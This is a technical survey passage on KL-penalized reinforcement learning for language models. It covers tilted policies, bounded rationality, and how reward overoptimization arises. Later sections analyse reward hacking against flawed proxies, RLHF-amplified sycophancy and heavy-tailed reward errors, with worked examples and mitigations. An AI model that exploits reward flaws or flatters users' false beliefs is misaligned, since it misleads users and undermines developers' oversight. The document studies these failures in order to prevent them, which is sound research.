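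Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the starting model because it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just generated. Training can then reinforce only answers that the model already gives with some frequency. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere can move the model toward text it would almost never have written.

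One study used GRPO without a KL term to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. As the models improved at the new task, their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task, but the models lost much more of their earlier abilities. The amount a model forgot closely followed the KL divergence from the base policy to the trained policy, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. RLHF penalizes the reverse divergence, which did nearly as well in the image-recognition experiment, at 93%.

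Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out which feature of reinforcement learning was responsible. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on the model's own fresh answers, and two used fixed data. One method in each pair also learned from incorrect answers. Both on-policy methods moved the model less from the base model for the same accuracy, while learning from incorrect answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. It finds that a model forgets much less during supervised fine-tuning when it generates new training answers every epoch, though answers from the initial model alone are not enough.

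Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with pass-or-fail rewards converges to the policy with the least divergence from the base among those that always pass. If the model can represent every policy, this is the filtered policy, which is also the limit of the tilted policy as $\alpha \to \infty$. The proof treats training as alternating between filtering the model's answers and refitting the model to those that pass. Ordinary small gradient steps can lead to a different policy.

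Suppose a model has two correct answers to a prompt, with base probabilities of 40% and 10%, and is wrong the other half of the time. The filtered policy would give the correct answers 80% and 20%. If training instead follows the gradient of expected reward on the network's raw scores for the three outcomes, the more common correct answer gains faster because the model samples it more often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the odds between the correct answers have grown from 4:1 to about 30:1. The policy has then lost much of its variety, though it is still fairly close to the base, at 0.76 nats compared with 0.64 for the tilted policy with the same success rate.

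An experiment with handwritten digits also shows that on-policy training does not reach the minimum divergence. A small network had to indicate whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so many policies were perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

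The length of training also matters because the inverse temperatures of successive updates add up, as they do when developers reset the reference model. Qu and colleagues show that $t$ exact updates, each at inverse temperature $1/\tau$, would produce the tilted policy at $\alpha = t/\tau$, so stopping early keeps the policy closer to the base. Real updates go only part of the way to the exact ones, so $t/\tau$ isn't a usable estimate of $\alpha$.

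### Entropy in place of a reference model

An entropy bonus might replace the KL penalty if the main danger of maximization were a loss of variety, and developers would then not need to run a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this replacement on summaries of Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and Pythia language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

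The smaller model overoptimized the reward at the learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, whatever the size of the entropy bonus. At a tenth of that rate, it won about half of its comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But it did about as well with no entropy bonus, so the improvement probably came from the lower learning rate. The larger model never beat its starting point, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty. Shrinking the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't help either.

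This may be because maximizing reward plus entropy gives, apart from an adjustment for length, a policy proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$, which is the tilted policy for a base that treats every possible text as equally likely. Under that policy, only a higher reward makes a fluent summary more likely than a string of random tokens. If the reward model wrongly gives some nonsense a high score, the entropy bonus does nothing to discourage it, whereas the KL penalty strongly discourages text that is very unlikely under the base model. In the failed runs, entropy rose as the summaries got worse.

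The failures also show that on-policy training is not always enough by itself. These runs were on-policy, but a learned reward has no threshold at which the incentive to move further from the starting point disappears. The two models diverged from their starting points by almost the same amount, but only the larger one collapsed, so the same KL divergence can be safe for one model and harmful for another. The KL penalty also needed careful tuning. Of two penalized runs that differed only in $\beta$, one produced good summaries and the other overoptimized.

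Jia and colleagues found that raising entropy also brought no lasting benefit on mathematics, where the rewards were checkable. They trained Qwen3-8B in two runs, each of which encouraged entropy in its own way for the first 500 steps and then switched to ordinary GRPO for another 500. Neither run ended with higher accuracy than one that used ordinary GRPO throughout.

### KL settings in recent models

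Several developers of open-weight models have disclosed that they use no KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's training recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero. Practice varies, however, and Lambert also lists a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in the open-instruct training code. To work out $\alpha$ from such a number, readers also need to know the scale of the rewards and how the developers normalize them.

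Developers of agents now worry more about a different kind of drift, between the version of the model that generates answers and the version being trained. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and the model being trained can change before the task ends. The generation software may also calculate slightly different probabilities from the training software. In TMax, instability was absent below five turns and increased beyond 10. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi therefore ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. This keeps each update close to the data behind it, but does not penalize the total distance from the base model.

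## Whether models trained with a KL penalty are bounded-rational

Training with a KL penalty is meant to produce the tilted policy, though it often stops before reaching it. Whether a model that does reach it is bounded-rational depends on what the theory requires besides a policy of that form.

### The case for the description

For any prompt, the ideal trained policy has exactly the form the theory derives for a bounded-rational agent. Ortega and colleagues hold that such an agent should take one random draw from this tilted policy, and that always taking the most likely option would violate its information constraints. A language model generating text at a sampling temperature of 1 makes one such draw. The model also departs from its original behavior only where the reward justifies it.

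The model never computes a trade-off between reward and divergence while it answers, but neither does the interrupted agent in Ortega and colleagues' account. The limit also need not be a shortage of computing time. Ortega and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ can summarize many different constraints on an agent's information, and they use the same formula for an agent that distrusts its own model of the world. Someone who calls the trained model bounded-rational can therefore count distrust of the reward model as one more constraint.

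### The case against

In the theory, a constraint prevents the agent from doing better, but a deployed language model faces no comparable constraint. Developers set the strength of the KL penalty and apply it only during training, so the model isn't penalized for departing from the base policy when it answers a user.

The computation a model needs to produce a token doesn't grow with $\alpha$ either, because training changes the values of the network's parameters but not their number. A rejection sampler needs more draws as $\alpha$ rises, while a network trained to reproduce the tilted policy needs one at any $\alpha$. Longer answers take more computation, but developers can change the length without changing the penalty, as Han and colleagues did with a bonus for short answers.

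The base policy is also an odd model of behavior without deliberation. In the theory, an agent with no resources keeps its prior, but a language model at $\alpha = 0$ is still a large network that uses as much computation per token as the tuned one. A defender of the bounded-rational interpretation can reply that the base policy stores the results of earlier learning, as a person's habits do. This explains why the base policy is good, but not why departing from it would take more computation.

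The strongest objection to calling these models bounded-rational is that Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for reasons unrelated to the effort of computing an answer, and later work gives similar reasons. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) says the penalty is used to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward, and to preserve linguistic competence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes KL regularization as a common countermeasure when rewards differ from what the designers want.

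Because these purposes differ, a bounded-rational agent would raise $\alpha$ and maximize if computation were unlimited, but developers with a flawed reward model would still want the penalty. Developers would have much less use for it if the reward were perfect, though the agent's computational limits would remain. Consistent with this, many developers have dropped the penalty for rewards that a program can check.

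### Limits on training and on designers' knowledge

A compromise is to call the training process bounded, even if the finished model isn't. A training run can sample only so many answers and take only so many steps. Stopping it at those limits resembles Ortega and colleagues' interrupted deliberation more closely than anything the deployed model does.

However, $\beta$ doesn't measure these limits. Han and colleagues' run ended far from the policy implied by its $\beta$, and unpenalized runs can stay close to the base model even though their $\alpha$ is formally infinite.

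The network's size is another real limit, but Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality describes it better, because that framework does not penalize changes to the program.

The bound may instead be in the designers' knowledge. They know the true utility $V$ only through a proxy $U$, and the penalty limits how far they act on that proxy, much as in the adversarial reading. This view best fits the stated reasons for the penalty. It also implies that developers should lower $\beta$ as their reward models improve. The move to checkable rewards partly supports this implication.

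But on this view, the bounded agent is the development team, and its limit is that it lacks knowledge of $V$. Ortega and colleagues' searching agent can evaluate any option it inspects, but it has too many to inspect. A team with unlimited computing power and the same human judgments would know no more about what people want. We can reasonably call the team bounded-rational in the ordinary sense, but that gives no reason to measure its ignorance in nats of divergence.

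### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Someone could try to settle the question by observing a model and checking whether it maximizes free energy. Without an independent reward, this check can't fail. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same answers as the base policy, choose any positive $\alpha$, and define

$$U_\pi(x,y) \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \;+\; c(x)$$

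where $c(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying $\pi_0$ by $e^{\alpha U_\pi}$ and rescaling returns $\pi$, so $\pi$ is the tilted policy for this reward. Researchers call $U_\pi$ the implicit reward.

Suppose a broken agent in the four-action example picks A, B, C and D equally often, regardless of their utilities. If we set A's implicit reward to zero, the agent is perfectly bounded-rational at $\alpha = 1$ for rewards of 0, 1.25, 2.05 and 4.25, and at $\alpha = 2$ for rewards half as large.

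A policy can acquire an implicit reward without any training. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) adds a list of attributes such as "Concise" to a user's prompt. This changes the probabilities of the model's answers, and the log ratio of new to old probabilities defines this reward. *EXACT* chooses the attributes that most favor the answers the user preferred in the past.

DPO deliberately uses the same freedom: developers adjust the policy until its implicit reward agrees with human comparisons. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states that, at the optimum, the difference in reward between two answers is $\beta$ times the difference in their log ratios, since the constant cancels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also uses an aligned model's log ratio, summed over tokens, in place of an explicit reward model. These are useful ways to represent a reward, but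 they provide no evidence of bounded rationality, because a badly trained model has an implicit reward too.

The same problem arises without a base policy. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must state its choice in a single token, its selection rule is exactly the conditional logit, a standard economic model of random choice, so its raw scores for the options can serve as utilities. Because this holds by construction, the paper adds six diagnostics that a model can fail, including whether its preferences are transitive and whether the odds between two options do not depend on the other options.

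### A test with an independent reward

The claim becomes testable once $U$ comes from somewhere other than the policy, such as the reward model used in training. Taking the logarithm of the tilted policy gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \;=\; \alpha\,U(x,y)\;-\;\log Z_\alpha(x)$$

If we plot the log ratios of many answers to one prompt against their rewards, the points should lie on a straight line with slope $\alpha$. Answers to other prompts should lie on parallel lines. The lines differ only in height, which depends on how often the base model earns high rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1 and $\alpha = 2$, the formula predicts these values:

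| Base model's pass rate | Log ratio of failing answers | Log ratio of passing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.49 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 50% | −1.43 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 90% | −1.91 | 0.09 | 2 |

Pooling answers from different prompts without allowing for the heights would therefore give a misleading slope.

The formula also predicts that answers to the same prompt with equal rewards have equal log ratios, so every passing answer to a prompt must become more likely by the same factor. The slope should equal $1/\beta$, after allowing for any normalization of the rewards, and halving $\beta$ in a second run should double it. Each line's intercept must equal $-\log Z_\alpha(x)$. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) shows how to estimate $Z_\alpha(x)$ by averaging $e^{\alpha U}$ over answers sampled from the base model.

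The broken agent fails the test because its log ratio rises unevenly, by 1.25, then 0.80, then 2.20, while utility rises by 1 at each step from A to D. The log ratio does increase with utility, so a positive correlation between the two is not enough to pass.

Anyone with both models and the reward model could run the test, because summing token log probabilities gives the exact log probability of any answer. The answers should come from both models to cover a wide range of rewards. However, no published study appears to have run the test on a model trained with RLHF.

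Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closest to this question in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, but they ask whether training on human preferences would make a model answer as people do. It would do so only if the preferences followed the log ratio between the distribution of human answers and the reference model. They estimated the human distribution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on human-written answers from three sources, then took the log ratio of each tuned model to the original.

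These log ratios nearly always ranked human answers above the original model's answers. But they agreed only weakly with people's preferences in three datasets, and the agreement fell to chance or reversed when Yuan and colleagues compared answers of similar length. The tuned models had learned to imitate people, not to earn a reward, so this result isn't evidence against the tilted policy in RLHF. But it shows that an implicit reward can be quite different from what people prefer, and that comparing it with independent preferences can detect the difference.

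*GIFT* (2026) measures something close to the slope. For a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, it divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length, then compares successful and failed answers to the same prompt. It uses the average gap to track how far training has moved the model from its base. Testing linearity would also require checking, without dividing by length, whether the gap is the same for every prompt and whether equally successful answers have equal log ratios.

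More familiar measurements, such as the square-root relationship between reward and KL divergence during RLHF, can't replace the test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explained this relationship with a series expansion. Near the base policy, a small change generally alters expected reward in proportion to its size and divergence in proportion to the square of its size, so many policies other than tilted policies would show the same pattern.

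*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares training methods by their free energy, which correctly ranks them by how close they are to the tilted policy. Computing the actual distance requires $Z_\alpha$, which is very hard to estimate when $\alpha$ is high.

Real models are probably not bounded-rational, for several reasons. A short run at a very small $\beta$ is unlikely to reach the required slope, and GRPO can give each prompt its own effective $\alpha$. In the earlier example of two correct answers whose odds grew from 4:1 to 30:1, the log ratios differ by 2 nats even though the rewards are equal.

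Learning on one prompt can also interfere with another, because all prompts share the same parameters. Under the tilted policy, the odds of passing rise by a factor of $e^\alpha$ on every prompt, so performance doesn't get worse on any of them. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) simulates reinforcement learning with a term that makes the model more confident where correct answers are already likely, and less likely to find correct answers that are rare. Without that term, performance in the simulation could not get worse on any prompt.

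A model that passed the test would follow the theory's formula for a known reward. This wouldn't show that the formula reflects limited processing, because the Bayesian and adversarial interpretations predict the same result.

### A cost on information about the situation

In another version of the theory, the penalty does measure a limit on information. The agent faces many situations $x$, each with probability $p(x)$, and the penalty measures how much its action depends on the situation. This penalty is the mutual information $I(X;A)$, the average KL divergence between the agent's policy in each situation and its average policy across all of them, $\bar\pi(a) = \sum_x p(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)$.

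Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, arrive at this version by asking which base policy is best when the agent must use the same one everywhere. For any shared base policy $\pi_0$,

$$\sum_x p(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0\big) \;=\; I(X;A)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi_0$, and it is zero when $\pi_0 = \bar\pi$. The best base policy is therefore the agent's average behavior. To find the solution, one guesses a base policy, calculates the tilted policy for each situation, averages these to get a new base policy, and repeats.

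*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* illustrates the effect with two equally likely tasks. One action earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise earns 0.7 in both. At $\alpha = 100$, the agent takes the best action for each task, which requires $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information about the task. At $\alpha = 1$, it always takes the compromise and uses no information, because splitting its base policy between the two specialized actions would give a free energy of only 0.62, less than the compromise's 0.7. The agent switches between these behaviors at $\alpha \approx 1.8$.

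The paper treats the agent as a communication channel from observations to actions. If the channel can carry only a certain number of nats, the agent cannot follow a policy that needs more, however it arrives at that policy. This limits the agent itself every time it acts.

The RLHF penalty doesn't limit how much information a model's answers carry about the prompt, because its base policy already depends on the prompt. Suppose a base model always gives one answer to the first of two equally common prompts and a different answer to the second. A tuned model that does the same has no KL penalty, but its answers carry 0.69 nats of information about the prompt. A model that gives every prompt the same reply can have an enormous KL penalty, even though its replies carry no information about the prompt.

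Economists call the mutual-information approach rational inattention, and they can test for it without knowing the utilities in advance. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) applies one such test to image classifiers by checking whether a set of inequalities has a solution. If there is none, no utilities and information costs could explain the classifiers' behavior, so they are not rationally inattentive. If there is one, a whole family of utilities and costs fits, so passing the test doesn't identify a single cost or a single $\alpha$. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) proposes the same approach for language models, partly because it regards self-attention, which weights different parts of a model's input, as a form of rational inattention.

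In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*, Leibfried and Braun trained networks with the information penalty to label handwritten digits, using the log probability of the correct label as utility. One version penalized how much the whole network's output depended on the image, measured against a running average of its outputs. The other penalized how much each neuron's activity varied around its own average.

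Leibfried and Braun trained the networks on 60,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others. With 4,096 neurons in each of two hidden layers, the error rate was 1.43% without an information cost, 1.26% with the cost on each neuron and 1.11% with the cost on the whole network. They chose $\alpha = 4$ for the whole-network version by checking smaller networks against the same test images, so the comparison may slightly favor their method.

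The penalty here applies to the network's own use of its input, so the bounded-rational description fits better than it does for RLHF. But the researchers chose the penalty's weight, and a forward pass takes as much computation with the penalty as without it. The networks also did worse on new images without the penalty, whereas an agent that is short of resources should do better when it gets more of them. Leibfried and Braun accordingly present the penalty as a way to prevent overfitting.

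## What a higher inverse temperature does when the reward is wrong

Developers justify the KL penalty mainly on the grounds that the proxy reward $U$ differs from the true utility $V$. Raising $\alpha$ raises the tilted policy's expected proxy reward at a rate equal to the variance of $U$ under that policy. Expected true utility may rise, stay flat or fall, depending on the covariance of $U$ and $V$ under the same policy.

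### The covariance identity

As $\alpha$ increases, each action's probability changes at the rate $\pi_\alpha(a)\,\big(U(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U]\big)$. Multiplying this by $V(a)$ and summing over actions gives the rate at which expected true utility changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[V] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[VU]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[V]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[U] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}(V,U)$$

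Raising the inverse temperature increases the average true utility $V$ as long as answers with above-average proxy reward $U$ under the current policy also tend to have above-average true utility, meaning $\mathrm{Cov}(V,U) > 0$. Substituting $V = U - X$, where $X$ is the error, gives $\mathrm{Cov}(V,U) = \mathrm{Var}(U) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,U)$. Average true utility therefore falls when the error rises, on average, by more than one unit for each extra unit of proxy reward.

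The covariance is taken under the current policy, so it changes with $\alpha$, and a high correlation under the base policy guarantees only that the first small increase in $\alpha$ helps. Suppose that in the four-action example the proxy is right about A, B and C, but D has a proxy reward of 3 and a true utility of 0. Under the base policy, the correlation between $U$ and $V$ is 0.90. Expected true utility rises from 0.38 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.06 at $\alpha \approx 1.7$, then falls toward zero. This is because tilting at first moves probability mostly from A to B and C, where the proxy is accurate, and later mostly from C to D.

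Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four patterns for true reward: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Their theorem that no other pattern is possible for a broad class of methods, including tilting and best-of-$n$, is too strong. Suppose four answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities of about 90%, 10%, one in ten thousand and one in a billion. Under tilting, expected true reward starts at 0.10, rises to 0.84 at $\alpha = 4.6$, falls to 0.17 at $\alpha = 9.2$ and then climbs toward 1. The theorem holds if true reward, as a function of proxy reward, changes direction at most once. Without that assumption, developers who see true reward start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling, or that a rise will last.

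### Sycophancy

The same covariance explains how training can strengthen a particular bad habit. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, let $g$ be any measure of behavior, such as 1 for a reply that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. They show that the total change from the base policy to the tilted policy is

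$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\,e^{\alpha U}\big)}{Z_\alpha}$$

The covariance is under the base policy, so developers can estimate it before training by sampling replies and scoring them. When $\alpha$ is small, the change is approximately $\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,U)$, and sycophancy grows if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. At larger $\alpha$, sycophancy grows if agreeing replies have a higher average $e^{\alpha U}$, which a few very high rewards can dominate.

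The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing replies earn 0 and the other 1% earn 5. Agreeing replies earn less on average, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the tilted policy agrees only 40% of the time. But at $\alpha = 2$ it agrees 97% of the time. A developer who tested only $\alpha = 0.5$ would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

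Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare answers. If these people favor replies that affirm the user's stance, the reward model learns to favor agreement, and optimization amplifies that preference. In their experiments, a substantial share of prompts had a reward gap in favor of agreement, and these gaps shifted behavior in every configuration they tested. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. Of the policies that meet this condition, the result has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tilted policy. In the example at $\alpha = 2$, subtracting 1.7 from the reward of every agreeing reply brings agreement back to 50%. The remedy works because the developers know which behavior to penalize.

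### A sudden change

A flaw that nobody has noticed can take over within a narrow range of $\alpha$. Suppose that ordinary answers have accurate rewards, which follow a standard normal distribution under the base policy. One flawed answer has a base probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 20, although it is really no better than an average answer, with a true utility of 0. The odds of the flawed answer against all the others are

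$$10^{-6}\; e^{\,20\alpha-\alpha^2/2}$$

to a very close approximation. The second term in the exponent is there because tilting also raises the probability of the better ordinary answers.

| $\alpha$ | Share of flawed answers | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 2.92 | 0.53 | 1.45 |
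| 0.7 | 48% | 10.06 | 0.36 | 6.13 |
| 0.8 | 87% | 17.42 | 0.11 | 11.61 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 19.94 | 0.00 | 13.75 |

Halving the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 2 to 1 changes the policy from giving mostly good answers to giving almost only the flawed one. Testing at a cautious setting is unlikely to reveal this. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the flawed answer appears about once in 2,600 answers, so someone who reads 100 of them has a 96% chance of missing it.

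The $\alpha$ at which the flawed answer takes over grows only logarithmically with its rarity. The answer reaches even odds at $\alpha \approx 0.7$, close to the negative logarithm of its base probability, divided by its reward. If its base probability were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, it would take over at $\alpha \approx 1.4$.

The share of flawed answers rises suddenly with $\alpha$ but gradually with divergence. As it goes from 12% to 48%, $\alpha$ increases by only 0.1, while the divergence increases by nearly 5 nats. Developers who hold a target divergence would therefore pass through the intermediate policies and have a better chance of noticing the problem. At 6 nats, they would still get flawed answers almost half the time.

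The example also shows that the relevant kind of error depends on $\alpha$. Aminian and colleagues account for this by measuring a reward model's quality with $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\alpha(V-U)^2}\big]$, which approaches the ordinary mean squared error as $\alpha \to 0$ and the largest squared error on any answer as $\alpha \to \infty$. A reward model can therefore have a very low average error on test data and still be unsafe to optimize strongly.

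### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI reported the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true utility. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. Then they optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold score.

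The gold score typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, two curves described the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so optimization against them could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

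When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory of the tilted policy predicts, but its gold score was no higher. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, so they compared its effect to early stopping. They warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

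This finding is expected with exact updates, because an unpenalized run passes through the tilted policies in order of increasing $\alpha$, and stopping it or penalizing it both select a point on that path. The finding also illustrates that the tilted policy, which has the best trade-off between divergence and proxy reward, need not have the best trade-off between divergence and true utility.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimization different methods have done. A policy can diverge a lot without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially.

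They considered whether ordinary noise could explain the decline. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high $U$ partly selects for errors that raise $U$, so true utility rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. They therefore attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

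### Later measurements

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, no method can improve true reward by more than

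$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits. A policy that moves $K$ nats from the reference policy can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, further divergence can't raise the bound.

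The limit on useful divergence therefore grows very slowly with data. If $pM$ is 1,000, the limit is 7.6 nats, which a tilted policy with standard normal rewards reaches at $\alpha \approx 3.9$. With a thousand times as much data, the limit is 14.5 nats, reached at $\alpha \approx 5.4$.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Results were almost the same with tilting instead of best-of-$n$. However, $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for this proxy when the labels were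 noisy. The data strongly support slow, logarithmic growth but provide weaker evidence for its exact form. They applied the tilting to a fixed pool of sampled answers and left tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

Other work qualifies the comparison with early stopping by showing that true reward doesn't depend only on how far a model has moved. In Çağatan and Akgün's entropy-bonus runs, only the larger of two models collapsed, although their divergences were similar. A still larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, also avoided immediate collapse, so the difference doesn't simply follow size.

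*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a possible reason why the path matters. The reference resets that beat a lower $\beta$ on true reward also led to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward. Sharp peaks in a proxy reward are more likely to be mistakes if similar answers have similar true utility. The paper therefore replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the reward's gradient, and reports better results in several kinds of training. Its theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and does not rule out convergence to a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

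Developers can also change the reward rather than the strength of optimization. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training against an ordinary proxy worked much better with a KL penalty than without one. After the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, the unpenalized policy did better than the penalized one. This is consistent with the covariance identity, because lowering the rewards of overrated answers removes the reason to stop early.

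### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors so far have had an upper bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study errors without one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

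The construction makes answers with extreme errors slightly more likely. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1, and true utility is independent of the error and follows a standard normal distribution. For a given threshold, the new policy draws with a small probability from the answers whose error exceeds the threshold, and otherwise draws from the rest in their base proportions.

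| Error threshold | Base probability | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Most that true utility could rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-36}$ | 0.001% | 15 million | 0.0007 | 0.04 |

The gain in proxy reward grows down the table while the divergence shrinks. The divergence is roughly the new probability of the extreme answers times the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one, and with a heavy tail that logarithm grows much more slowly than the error. The last column gives the limit $\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain in true utility when utility is standard normal. For these policies true utility doesn't rise at all, because the extreme answers are no better than any others.

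With such a reward there is no tilted policy. The normalizing total $Z_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\alpha U}]$ is infinite for every positive $\alpha$, so the formula can't produce probabilities that sum to one. The free-energy objective has no maximum either. If the reward is capped at some level $c$, the tilted policy for the capped reward exists, and its free energy under the original reward is at least $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\alpha\min(U,c)}]$. This bound grows without limit as $c$ rises, so for every policy there is a better one. No increase in $\beta$ fixes this.

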